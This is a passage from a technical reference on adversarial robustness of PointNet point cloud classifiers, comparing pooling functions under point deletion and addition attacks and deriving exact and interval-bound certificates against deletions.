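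Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is more robust if its prediction depends on more points. One or two points account for the top 20% of the contributions with max pooling, compared with about 12 with sum pooling. The results for max, average and sum pooling fit this idea, since the attack succeeds less often as the number of supporting points rises. Median pooling is an exception, because the attack almost never works on it even though it has fewer supporting points than average pooling and only two or three of them account for the top 20%.

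The difference between sum and average pooling is also hard to explain by pooling alone. For clouds of 1,024 points, the sum is 1,024 times the average, so the two networks can compute the same functions. The gap of 28 percentage points in attack success must therefore come from training, perhaps because sum pooling passes much larger numbers to the head. Training may also explain some of the gap between max pooling and the others.

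### Why median pooling resists the attack

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, so moving one point can shift it by at most one place, however extreme the new value is. In the five-point cloud used earlier, the values of feature 1 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If an attacker moves point c and raises its value from 0.2 to 100, the maximum jumps from 0.9 to 100 and the average from 0.46 to about 20, but the median rises only from 0.3 to 0.8. In a cloud of 1,024 points, neighbouring values near the median are usually much closer together, so moving one point has very little effect on it. The few successful attacks needed only a short move, which suggests that those clouds were already close to a change of class.

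This protection disappears when an attacker moves every point slightly, because the whole list then shifts, including its middle. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) tested such an attack, which changes every coordinate by up to 0.05, in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. After adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked clouds, PointNet's accuracy under attack was 7.5% with median pooling, 16.1% with max pooling and 25.1% with sum pooling.

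Sun and colleagues found that gradient attacks on median pooling need many more steps to raise the loss. The short attacks used in training therefore fail to find the worst examples, so the network never learns to resist them. The same slowness could also have weakened the one-point attack, so the 0.9% figure may make median pooling look somewhat more robust than it is. But an attack on a single point can shift the median by at most one place in the sorted list, whatever search method it uses.

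### Pooling that sorts the values

Max, sum and median pooling each apply a fixed rule to the values of a feature. Sun and colleagues compared them with pooling functions with trainable weights. Attention pooling learns one weight for each point and applies it to all of that point's features. Sorting-based pooling arranges the values of each feature from largest to smallest and learns how to combine them based on their rank.

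Their own design, DeepSym, works in three steps.

1. A linear layer mixes the features of each point.
2. For each feature separately, DeepSym sorts the values of all points in descending order.
3. A small network with five layers, shared by all features, turns each sorted list into one pooled value.

With suitable weights, DeepSym is equivalent to max or sum pooling. The following results are for PointNet trained adversarially on ModelNet40. FSPool and SoftPool are earlier sorting-based methods.

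| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention (simplest version) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

With stronger attacks during training and no random rotation of the training clouds, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 18.5% for max pooling. DeepSym has about 1.4 million trainable parameters and takes 3.1 milliseconds per cloud, compared with 0.8 million and 2.2 milliseconds for max pooling.

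Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of max pooling to how it passes on gradients. For each feature, only the point with the maximum value receives a gradient, so the other 1,023 values contribute nothing to learning in that step. Sorting-based pooling can pass gradients to every point. This explanation concerns how well adversarial training works, so it may not apply to a network trained normally.

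The attacks in the main experiments shift points but don't delete any, so these predictions about deletion are based on DeepSym's design. When a cloud has a different number of points, DeepSym stretches or compresses the sorted list to its training length. Randomly deleting half the points barely changes the shape of this list, so DeepSym may well tolerate random thinning. However, it is generally not exactly invariant to deletion. Deleting even a low-valued point changes the list, which may change the pooled value unless the trained weights happen to ignore that part of the list.

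### Attention pooling in CAP

Ding, Jiang and colleagues, in *CAP*, combined a new pooling layer with a new training method. The layer has a learned vector ω_c for each class c, and gives point i, with features h_i, the weight

α_{i,c} = exp(h_i · ω_c / τ) / Σ_{c′} exp(h_i · ω_{c′} / τ).

For each class, the layer sums the features of all points using these weights. It then combines the sums into one pooled feature. The constant τ keeps the weights from concentrating on a few points. The training method pulls together the pooled features of objects in the same class and pushes apart those of different classes.

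Ding and colleagues tested nine attacks that add or shift points, but none that delete them. On average, the attacks succeeded on 70.2% of clouds for an ordinary PointNet and on 2.7% for PointNet with CAP, while clean accuracy rose slightly from 86.2% to 86.8%. The two models differ in both pooling and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pooling contributes.

As printed, each point's weights sum to 1 over the classes, but each class's weights do not sum to 1 over the points. The pooled feature is therefore a weighted sum that shrinks when points are deleted. CAP selects a subset of points before pooling, which can prevent this shrinkage if the subset always has the same size. Even then, deleting a point can change which points CAP selects.

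To estimate robustness, Ding and colleagues randomly add, delete and shift points, record how far the pooled feature moves, and use extreme value theory to extrapolate to the largest possible movement. They call this certification, but it does not guarantee robustness to deletion, because random sampling can miss a rare, harmful set of deletions.

### What deletion would do to each pooling function

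Robustness to a moved point does not directly imply robustness to deletion, as two invented features show. Suppose that in a cloud of 1,024 points, feature A is 1 for ten points, such as those on an antenna, and 0 for the rest. Feature B is 1 for 500 points, such as those on a tabletop, and 0 for the rest. An adversary deletes ten points with the value 1.

| Pooling | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
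| Max | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Average | 0.0098 → 0 | 0.488 → 0.483 |
| Sum | 10 → 0 | 500 → 490 |
| Median | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The average-pooled value changes by less than 0.01 in both cases, but this doesn't guarantee robustness. The antenna contributed only 0.0098 to feature A to begin with, and if the head is sensitive enough to use such a small signal, losing it can still change the prediction. If the head isn't that sensitive, the network must recognise the object by features that many points share, which are harder to remove with a few deletions. Average pooling may therefore make a network more robust by making small details less useful, which would also help explain the lower clean accuracy with average pooling.

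Median pooling ignores the antenna, but it can be sensitive to deleted points in other features. Feature B has 524 zeros and 500 ones. If the adversary deletes 25 of the points with value zero, ones become the majority and the median jumps from 0 to 1, while the maximum stays at 1.

Sum and average pooling were equivalent for clouds of a fixed size, but they behave differently when points are deleted at random. Deleting half the points roughly halves every sum, so the head receives values outside its usual range, while the averages stay about the same. The low success rate of the one-point attack on sum pooling is therefore no reason to expect sum pooling to tolerate missing points. Running the same random and chosen deletions on all of these versions of PointNet would test this directly, but none of the pooling experiments described here did so.

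### Why adding a point can do more than deleting one

Max pooling responds very differently to deletions and additions. Let h_j^(k)(S) be the kth-largest value of feature j in the cloud S. For a PointNet without T-Nets, deleting a set D of t points gives

h_j^(t+1)(S) ≤ u_j(S∖D) ≤ u_j(S).

A single deletion can therefore lower a pooled value only to the runner-up value, and no deletion can raise it. Adding a set A of points from an allowed region B gives

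u_j(S) ≤ u_j(S ∪ A) ≤ max(u_j(S), sup over x in B of h_j(x)).

The upper limit here depends on the largest value of h anywhere in the region, whether or not the cloud has a point with a similar value. Moving a point is a deletion plus an addition, so it can lower some pooled values and raise others.

Adding a point can also affect more features than deleting one. Deleting a point changes only the features for which it alone holds the maximum, which is two or three features for an average critical point in the networks described earlier. One added point can raise all 1,024 features if h allows it. The attacker can also place an added point anywhere, but can delete only existing points.

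Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, measured how few added points are enough to fool a classifier. Their attack first adds copies of existing points, which leaves the output unchanged. It then moves the copies by gradient steps, while penalising the number of points used and their distance from the object. On ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, it fooled PointNet 89.0% of the time with an average of 38 added points. The result stayed within a Hausdorff distance of about 0.02 of the original cloud, so added points can be effective without being obvious outliers.

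By comparison, the point-detachment attack left PointNet with 78.9% accuracy after 40 deletions, while moving a single point was enough to change the prediction in nearly every cloud. Part of this difference may come from the search methods. An attacker can use gradients to adjust an added point's position continuously, whereas the deletion attacks search greedily over which points to delete. The inequalities prove that deletions have less room to raise a pooled value or lower it far, but how much this affects the prediction depends on the head.

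Critical points also matter in attacks that move points. About half of the points that Kim and colleagues' attack moved were critical, and about 80% were critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. But choosing critical points is not enough. When Kim and colleagues used Wicker and Kwiatkowska's critical-point rule to choose which points to move, the success rate was only 19.0%, compared with 89.4% for their own method.

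### PointNet's scores for dropped and added points

ModelNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted ModelNet40 clouds that Ren, Pan and Liu introduced in 2022, can test this asymmetry without an adversary. Four of its corruptions remove or add points, either across the whole cloud (Drop-G and Add-G) or locally (Drop-L and Add-L). The corruption error is a network's error rate divided by DGCNN's on the same clouds, so a score below 1 is better than DGCNN's. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) lists the following scores, among others. The last three networks are pre-trained models.

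| Network | Drop-G | Drop-L | Add-G | Add-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 0.500 | 1.072 | 2.980 | 1.593 |
| PointNet++ | 0.641 | 1.802 | 0.614 | 0.993 |
| RSCNN | 0.806 | 1.517 | 0.712 | 1.153 |
| PAConv | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.085 | 1.298 |
| SimpleView | 1.242 | 1.357 | 0.983 | 0.844 |
| Point-MAE | 0.464 | 0.763 | 1.075 | 1.265 |
| ULIP-2 | 0.492 | 0.734 | 0.386 | 0.862 |
| Uni3D-B | 0.415 | 0.787 | 0.444 | 0.833 |

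PointNet has the best score for scattered deletion among the five older networks, and is close to the much newer pre-trained ones. It has the worst score in both columns for added points. Converted using DGCNN's accuracies on the benchmark, PointNet's scores give accuracies of about 88% for Drop-G, 78% for Drop-L, 12% for Add-G and 56% for Add-L, compared with 90.7% on clean clouds.

Results on ModelNet40-C, a separate benchmark, show a similar pattern. PointNet misclassifies 93.6% of clouds with added background points. Among the networks that Li and colleagues list, before any special tuning, the next-worst misclassifies 57.9%. On clouds with pieces cut out of the object, PointNet misclassifies 12.0%, close to the group's lowest error rate of 10.7%.

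These results fit the inequalities, but max pooling is only part of the explanation. PointNet++ also uses max pooling at every stage, yet its score for Add-G is 0.614. The effect of an added point depends on the features the network computes for it, and PointNet++ computes features from local neighbourhoods instead of single positions.

PointNet does worse on Drop-L than on Drop-G, as expected if nearby points usually supply the runner-up values. But the benchmark deletes patches at random locations, so even Drop-L is a poor test of the worst case.

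### Training on clouds without their most influential points

One remedy for a network that relies too heavily on a few points is to remove them and make it classify the rest. Refocusing, a method by Levi and Gilboa (2025), does this using the count of feature maxima. Li and colleagues describe the steps of the method, which they adopted for their point-selection fine-tuning.

1. Count the feature maxima that each point holds.
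2. Divide the counts by their total, so that they form a probability distribution p over the n points.
3. Compute the normalised entropy H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln n. It is 1 if all points hold equally many features, and 0 if one point holds them all.
4. Keep the (1 − H) · n points with the lowest counts, and discard the others.

Levi and Gilboa observed that points with many maxima in a corrupted cloud are often outliers, so the method discards them. In a clean cloud, it also discards points that it would need to keep under the critical-set theorem. Suppose that 429 of 1,024 points are critical and that each holds an equal share of the features. H is then about 0.87, so the method keeps about 128 points. The other 595 points hold no maxima, so none of the 128 is critical. The approach can still work, because the remaining points supply new maxima and the network can learn to classify thinned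 clouds.

Li and colleagues combined this selection with two other changes. They froze the pre-trained network and trained a small additional network to adapt it, and added a filter that reduces noise in the features. For ULIP-2, the mean corruption error over all seven corruptions in ModelNet-C was 0.863 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.656 with point selection alone and 0.530 with all three changes. Point selection therefore accounted for much of the improvement, but this average includes noise, rotation and added points as well as deletion.

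The desensitizing method of 2025 first trains a network in the usual way to get Shapley values, which it uses to rank points. It then trains the network again on distorted clouds that lack their highest-ranked points, varying the share of removed points between batches. It also trains the network to give similar class probabilities for the complete and the reduced cloud, to make up for the lost information.

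The table below shows how much each method changes accuracy, in percentage points. The rows for point-selection fine-tuning are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, with accuracies calculated from the corruption errors. The other rows come from *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* and are relative to standard training, with accuracy measured on PointCloud-C, a benchmark similar to ModelNet-C.

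| Method | Network | Scattered deletion | Local deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point selection | Point-BERT | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Point selection | Point-MAE | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Point selection | ULIP-2 | +4.8 | −1.7 |
| Point selection | Uni3D-B | +2.2 | −4.1 |
| Desensitizing | PointNet++ | +18.0 | +16.1 |
| Desensitizing | PointNetMeta-S | +20.8 | +5.1 |
| Desensitizing | APES (global) | +7.9 | +1.6 |
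| Desensitizing | APES (local) | +5.4 | +1.5 |

Point selection improves tolerance of scattered deletion but reduces tolerance of missing patches in all four networks, probably because it discards more points from a cloud that has already lost part of its surface. Cleaning methods caused the same problem after the saliency attack. On ScanObjectNN-C, a benchmark based on scans of real objects, point selection even made Point-BERT and Point-MAE less tolerant of scattered deletion.

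The desensitizing method improves both scores for every network, but it is unclear whether the gain comes from removing influential points in particular. Training on clouds of varying size should itself improve tolerance of random deletion, since much of the accuracy PointNet lost on very sparse clouds came from the mismatch between training and test clouds. The main comparison has no version that removes the same number of random points during training. It does include RSMix, which mixes pieces of different clouds and doesn't rank points by influence. For local deletion, RSMix did better than desensitizing on all four networks, for example 79.5% against 71.1% on PointNet++.

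All the gains in the table are for random deletion, because neither benchmark has an adversary who chooses the points. The desensitizing paper finds that removing the highest-ranked points does more damage than removing random ones, but this experiment uses networks with standard training, so it doesn't measure whether the new training reduces the weakness. Li and colleagues also report scores for point selection on corruption benchmarks, not accuracy under a deletion attack. The gain from these methods when an adversary chooses the points is therefore unknown.

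An experimenter could measure the effect of retraining by running the saliency attack on each network before and after it, computing new saliency scores for the retrained network. Even a good result would need to be checked against other attacks, because training against one attack may not protect against another. In Ding and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained PointNet, one point-shifting attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but another still succeeded 100% of the time.

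## Exact guarantees by searching over critical points

By itself, the critical-set theorem guarantees an unchanged prediction only when no point in C_S is deleted. Every cloud has at least one critical point, so the theorem gives no guarantee against an adversary who can choose even one point to delete.

The theorem of Qi and colleagues shows which deletions need no checking, and a computer can check all the rest when the deletion budget is very small. The one-point test, the search for larger budgets, the counterexamples and the hardness proof in this section are this reference's own derivations from that theorem. Unless stated otherwise, they apply to the basic PointNet without T-Nets, on clouds that are not renormalised after deletion.

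### One deleted point

A simple test settles the case t = 1.

1. Run the network on the full cloud S, and record the predicted class and the critical set C_S.
2. For each point x in C_S, run the network on S∖{x}.
3. If every run gives the original class, the cloud has a certificate for t = 1. If some run gives another class, deleting that x is a successful attack.

The non-critical points don't need to be tested, because deleting one of them leaves the scores unchanged. The test is exact because it gives either a proof of robustness or an attack for every cloud. It takes one initial run plus one run per critical point, which is at most K + 1 = 1,025 runs for the usual network, even if the cloud has 10,000 points.

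As an example, take the five-point cloud used earlier and a head whose margin is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 1.95.

| Deleted | Pooled feature | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.25 |
| a | (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.15 |
| b | (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.15 |
| c | (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.15 |
| a and b | (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) | −0.45 |

The margin stays positive after deleting a, b or c, and deleting d or e changes nothing, so no single deletion changes the prediction. Deleting a and b together does change it. The largest certified budget is therefore 1.

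Deleting both a and b reduces the margin by 0.7, although deleting either one alone reduces it by only 0.1. Point b has the second-largest value in feature 1, after a, so the feature's maximum falls to 0.3 when both are deleted. Adding the losses from single deletions would have incorrectly predicted a loss of 0.2 and a remaining margin of 0.05.

### The order in which to delete points

For t = 2, testing only pairs within the original critical set {a, b, c} misses successful deletions. Deleting b and d gives a margin of −0.15, and deleting c and d gives −0.05. Since d becomes critical once b or c is deleted, a search that updates the critical set after each deletion would find both pairs. The following lemma shows that such a search never misses a smallest successful deletion.

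**Lemma.** Let D be a smallest set of points whose deletion changes the prediction for S. Then we can order the points of D so that each one belongs to the critical set of the cloud that remains just before it is deleted.

1. Suppose that we have already deleted some of the points of D, but not all. Call the deleted ones E and the remaining cloud R = S∖E.
2. Assume that none of the other points of D is in the critical set C_R. Deleting them all from R would then leave the scores unchanged, by the theorem.
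3. That deletion turns R into S∖D, so the network predicts the same class for S∖E as for S∖D. Deleting E alone would therefore already change the prediction.
4. But E is smaller than D, which contradicts the choice of D. At least one remaining point of D must therefore be in C_R, and we delete it next.
5. Starting with E empty and repeating this step puts all of D in order.

The lemma leads directly to a search that tries deleting each critical point of the full cloud separately, computes the critical set of each resulting cloud, and repeats the process on those clouds until t points are gone. If none of these clouds gets a different class, the original has a certificate for t. If the search tries all single deletions, then all pairs, then all triples, and so on, the first deletion it finds that changes the class is as small as possible.

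In the five-point cloud, the search tests five different pairs out of ten, and three of them change the prediction.

The proof uses only one property of max pooling, which is that deleting points outside C_R doesn't change the scores for R. The full PointNet also has this property if C_R includes the critical points of both T-Nets and of the final pooling. The one-point test and the search are therefore still exact for it, but there are more points to try.

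### Hitting sets

Searches of this kind have long been used to diagnose faults. *DynamicHS* (2020) describes Reiter's HS-Tree, which looks for minimal sets of faulty components that would explain a system's misbehavior. Each node of the tree holds a conflict, a set of components that cannot all be working, and has one branch for each component in it. The critical set corresponds to a conflict because a successful deletion must include at least one of its points. HS-Tree skips any node whose path contains a diagnosis it has already found, and a search over deletions can do the same.

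In related research on explaining classifiers, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connects minimal sets of input values that are enough to guarantee a prediction with minimal sets of values that one has to change to alter it. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), every set of the first kind shares at least one element with every set of the second, and each set is a minimal hitting set for the sets of the other kind.

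For point deletion, a set of the first kind guarantees the prediction if all its points survive, whatever else the adversary deletes. In the example with the constant 1.95, the minimal sets of this kind are {b, c}, {b, d} and {a, d}, so two points can be enough even though the critical set has three. Since {b, c} and {a, d} have no point in common, one deletion can damage only one of them, which proves the budget of 1 without any search. In general, t + 1 such sets, no two of which share a point, certify the prediction against t deletions. The critical set always guarantees the prediction, but a second set is harder to find because it requires showing that the prediction holds whichever of the other points survive.

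### What the search costs

Wicker and Kwiatkowska counted around 475 critical points in clouds of 2,048, so the one-point test needs about 475 runs. If the critical set stayed about this size after each deletion, the search would try about 475² ≈ 226,000 sequences of two deletions and 475³ ≈ 107 million sequences of three. Most of these sequences repeat an earlier set of points in a different order, and a program can skip them.

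The number of different pairs has a simple upper limit.

- The original critical set contains 475 × 474 / 2 = 112,575 pairs.
- A critical point stays critical for as long as it survives, since deleting other points can't make it lose its maximum. A new point becomes critical only by taking over a feature from a deleted one.
- Each of the 1,024 features has one holder and one successor, so at most 1,024 pairs consist of an original critical point and a newcomer.

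The search therefore tests at most 113,599 pairs. A similar count for t = 3 gives 17,749,325 triples of original critical points, at most 485,376 triples with one newcomer, and at most 302,974 with two. The last figure allows for an extreme case where one point holds 550 features.

The times below assume that PointNet processes a million points per second, the speed Qi and colleagues report on a graphics card of that period. They exclude the smaller sets that the search tests first, which add very little time.

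| Budget | All sets of exactly t points | Time | Sets in the search | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 1 | 2,048 | 4 seconds | 475 | 1 second |
| t = 2 | 2,096,128 | 72 minutes | at most 113,599 | 4 minutes |
| t = 3 | about 1.43 billion | 34 days | at most 18.5 million | 11 hours |

A program can avoid most of this work, because deleting a point doesn't change the features of the others. It can compute all the features once, store the t + 1 largest values of each feature with the points that supply them, and look up the new pooled feature for every deletion. Then only the head has to run again. The head takes less than 1% of the 148 million operations that Qi and colleagues count for the basic network, so the eleven hours for t = 3 could in principle shrink to a few minutes. This shortcut doesn't work for the full PointNet, where a deletion can change a T-Net matrix and therefore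 all the features. The limits on the number of newcomers don't hold there for the same reason.

Even so, exact search can't go much beyond proving that a cloud withstands two or three deletions, because the original critical set alone contains about 2.1 billion subsets of four points and 1.5 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's published examples of successful attacks on PointNet needed 26 and 32 changes, so for most clouds the search will probably stop far short of the number at which known attacks start to succeed.

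### Does exhaustive ISO find the smallest deletion?

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also present their attack, ISO, as a verification method. They claim in a theorem that ISO finds the smallest successful deletion if it runs until it has tried every order of the critical points. They argue that trying every order is an exhaustive search, and that putting back unnecessary points at the end makes the result for each order as small as possible. But two features of the published procedure break this argument.

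First, ISO deletes a point only if doing so does not raise the network's confidence in the original class. One example is a cloud of three points with two classes and the margin u₁ − u₂ − u₃ − 0.1.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| w | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin is 0.5 for the full cloud. Deleting v alone raises it to 0.6, and deleting w alone raises it to 0.7, because each point also supports the rival class. Deleting both also removes the support for the original class, and the margin falls to −0.1. ISO rejects both v and w, whichever it tries first, so it never finds this deletion. The search based on the lemma would delete v even though this raises the margin, and then delete w.

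The second problem is that ISO computes the critical set once and goes through the whole list before computing it again. In the five-point cloud, let the margin be u₁ + 4u₂ − 2.5. The only pair whose deletion changes the prediction is {c, d}, which gives a margin of −0.4. ISO starts with the critical set {a, b, c} and can't consider d until it has processed all three points. No deletion raises the confidence, and deleting any two of the three points doesn't change the prediction, so ISO deletes all three regardless of order, which gives a margin of −0.2. It then tries to put them back, but restoring any one of them restores the original class. ISO therefore reports a deletion of three points when two are enough. This deletion is minimal in the sense that every deleted point is needed, but it is not the smallest, and the proof treats minimal and smallest as the same.

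Ties cause a further gap. Suppose the cloud contains two copies of each of the five points and the constant is again 1.95. No point is then critical under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition, so ISO has nothing to delete, although removing both copies of a and b changes the prediction. A search using this definition would wrongly certify the cloud for every budget. The lemma avoids the problem because C_S always includes one point for each feature. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's shortcut for PointNet, which includes all tied points, is also safe and only adds branches to the search.

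The theorem would hold for the basic PointNet if the procedure updated the critical set after each deletion, tried every point in it regardless of the effect on confidence, handled ties in one of these ways, and kept the smallest successful deletion. These changes turn ISO into the search described above. The theorem also covers VoxNet, but the changes don't make it true there, because deleting points outside VoxNet's critical set can change the scores.

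Trying every order is also far more work than necessary. A list of 475 points has 475! orders, a number with more than 1,000 digits. In a search limited to t deletions, the order of the points left in place doesn't matter. In their experiments, Wicker and Kwiatkowska stopped ISO after a few seconds per ModelNet cloud, so the guarantee would not apply to those results even if the theorem were correct. The deletions that ISO found are still valid attacks.

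### Finding the critical set from outputs alone

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also state a theorem that the critical set can be determined from the outputs alone if all weights in the head are non-zero. This is false because, as explained earlier, an inactive ReLU unit can keep a change in the pooled feature from affecting the output. Even without ReLU units, two changes can cancel. If deleting a point lowers two pooled features by 0.1 each, and their weights are +1 and −1, the output stays the same.

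For a budget of one point, these gaps don't matter. Someone with access only to the outputs can delete all n points in turn and check whether the class changes, without knowing which points are critical. For larger budgets, a hidden critical point can lead to a false certificate. Take the five-point cloud and the margin

0.1 − max(0, 2.05 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃).

The sum of the pooled values is 2.2 for the full cloud and at least 2.1 after any single deletion, so the hidden unit stays at zero and the margin stays at 0.1. An output-only search would find no critical points and certify the cloud for any budget. Deleting both a and b lowers the sum to 1.5, which activates the unit and reduces the margin to −0.45. All the weights in this head are non-zero, as the theorem requires.

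The gap had no visible effect in the only experiment that compared the two versions of ISO. Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that at each of 25%, 50% and 75% deletion, PointNet's accuracy on objects from KITTI was the same whether or not ISO had access to the network's internals. The output-only version took an average of 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1. Equal accuracy under a time-limited attack doesn't show that the output-only version found every critical point, so a certificate should use the point features directly.

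### Why large budgets are hard

The computation needed for the search grows steeply with t, and probably no method can avoid this for every network and cloud. A similar problem occurs in planning networks of facilities such as emergency stations. In the r-interdiction covering problem, an adversary removes r facilities to leave as few customers covered as possible. *Adversarial Training for Robust Coverage Network under Worst-case Facility Losses* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as part of a larger planning problem. A pooled value falls only when the adversary has deleted every point that attains it, just as a customer loses cover only when every facility that covers it is gone.

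*The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and colleagues, 2016) studies the closest abstract version of this problem. Given a collection of points and a list of sets of points, the task is to choose k points that completely contain as many of the sets as possible. For max pooling, the sets are M_1, …, M_K, where M_j contains the points that attain the maximum of feature j, and deleting the chosen points lowers as many pooled values as possible. The problem is NP-hard even when every set has two members, so that the sets are the edges of an ordinary graph. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore solve all instances in polynomial time.

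A reduction from the graph problem proves that deletion certificates are hard to compute, which this similarity alone does not. The graph problem is to decide, for any given graph with n vertices and K edges, whether some k of its vertices, with k < n, have at least p edges among them.

1. Create a cloud with one point for each vertex, placed at different positions along a line.
2. Create one feature for each edge, equal to 1 at the two points that the edge joins and 0 at all others. A ReLU network of moderate size can compute these features, since each only has to take given values at n positions.
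3. Give the head the margin u₁ + … + u_K − K + p − ½.

A pooled value falls from 1 to 0 exactly when the adversary deletes both ends of its edge. Deleting a set D with e(D) edges among its points therefore leaves a margin of p − ½ − e(D), which is negative exactly when e(D) is at least p. An adversary with budget k can change the prediction exactly when some k vertices of the graph have at least p edges among them. A fast method for deciding whether a given cloud and network of this form have a certificate would also solve this graph problem quickly.

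The construction doesn't depend on exact ties, because lowering one of the two values for each edge by less than 1/(2K) never changes the sign of the margin. The construction also needs only a linear head, so the difficulty comes from the pooling and not from hidden units in the head.

An approximate answer could still give a guarantee. If a method always found a successful deletion at most α times the size of the smallest one, and it returned s points, then no deletion of fewer than s/α points could succeed. Chlamtáč and colleagues give such a method for choosing p of m sets that together contain as few points as possible, with α = 2√m. With 1,024 features, α is 64, so the method would have to return more than 128 points to certify a budget of even two deleted points. It also applies only if the features are 0 or 1 and the head just counts how many have been lost.

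The hardness result applies to budgets that grow with the cloud and to networks built to be difficult. For any fixed t, the number of sets grows only as a power of n, which is why budgets of two and three are feasible. Special structure can also make the problem easier. Chlamtáč and colleagues solve it exactly in polynomial time when the points lie along a line and each set consists of consecutive points. Their method doesn't apply directly to a trained PointNet, whose features respond to regions of three-dimensional space, but trained networks may have other regularities that a search could use. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* notes that modern solvers can find minimum hitting sets in practice, although that problem is also NP-hard. Tests would have to show whether these solvers could certify ten or more deletions for a head with 768 hidden units.

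## Guarantees from bounding the pooled feature

Exact search checks the possible sets of deleted points one by one, so it becomes too slow beyond two or three deletions. A faster approach encloses the pooled features from all possible deletions in one simple region and tries to prove that the predicted class scores highest everywhere in that region. Every certificate it produces is correct, but it may fail to certify a cloud that is safe, and a failure doesn't identify deletions that would change the prediction.

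As with the exact search, the bounds on deletion were derived for this reference unless a source is named. They assume the basic PointNet without renormalisation unless stated otherwise.

### A box around the pooled feature

Let h_j^(t+1)(S) again be the (t+1)th-largest value of feature j in the cloud S. For every set D of at most t points,

h_j^(t+1)(S) ≤ u_j(S∖D) ≤ u_j(S).

The lower limit holds because at least one of the t + 1 points with the largest values survives. The K intervals form a box that contains every pooled feature the adversary can produce. The intervals for the five-point cloud used earlier are as follows.

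| Feature | Full cloud | t = 1 | t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The interval for each individual feature is as narrow as possible, because deleting the t points with the largest values of that feature reaches the lower limit and deleting nothing reaches the upper limit.

Computing the box also takes little extra computation. Every prediction already computes the features of all points, so the only added step is to find the t + 1 largest values of each feature.

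### Interval bound propagation

The next step is to find how small the margin can get inside the box. Interval bound propagation gives a lower limit by replacing every number in the head with an interval. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used it for image classifiers whose input pixels an adversary may change slightly. The same steps work for PointNet's head.

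1. Write the interval of each pooled value as a centre μ = (upper + lower) / 2 and a radius r = (upper − lower) / 2.
2. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Batch normalisation with stored values is also linear, so W and b can include it.
3. For a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval. This is correct because a ReLU never decreases when its input increases.
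4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last hidden layer.
5. For each rival class, write the predicted class's score minus the rival's score as one linear function of the last hidden layer. Its lower limit is its centre minus its radius.
6. If this limit is positive for every rival, the cloud has a certificate for t deletions.

Step 5 gives a tighter bound than computing an interval for each score separately. Suppose two scores are z + 1 and z, where z lies between 0 and 5. The first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 5, so separate intervals allow a difference of −4. Subtracting the scores before computing the bound gives the correct difference of 1.

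A small head with two hidden units shows how the steps work together:

z₁ = max(0, u₁ − u₂), z₂ = max(0, u₂ + u₃ − 1), margin = z₁ + z₂ − 0.25.

For t = 1, the three pooled values have centres 0.85, 0.55 and 0.65, each with a radius of 0.05. The input of the first unit has centre 0.30 and radius 0.10, so it lies between 0.20 and 0.40. The input of the second unit lies between 0.10 and 0.30. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. The margin is therefore at least 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.05, so no single deletion can change the prediction.

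For t = 2, both hidden units may drop to zero, so the lower limit on the margin is −0.25 and we get no certificate. The cloud is in fact vulnerable, because deleting a and b gives a margin of −0.05.

Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. For deletion, only the head has to run on intervals. The box grows with t, and the lower limit never rises as the box grows, so a binary search finds the largest certified t. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the search takes about ten interval runs of the head.

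### Why the method can fail on a safe cloud

In the earlier example, the margin was u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 1.95. For t = 1, the lower corner of the box is (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), where the margin is −0.05, so the method gives no guarantee, even though the exact test found a margin of at least 0.15 after every single deletion. The bound is too pessimistic because the lower corner reduces all three features at once. One deletion can reduce only one of them, since a, b and c each supply the maximum for one feature.

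This problem is much larger in a trained network, where around 475 critical points may share the 1,024 features. With t = 1, the box allows all 1,024 pooled values to fall at once. If every fall reduced the margin by the same amount, the box would overstate the effect of deleting an average critical point by a factor of about 475, and the effect of deleting a point that holds 50 features by a factor of about 20.

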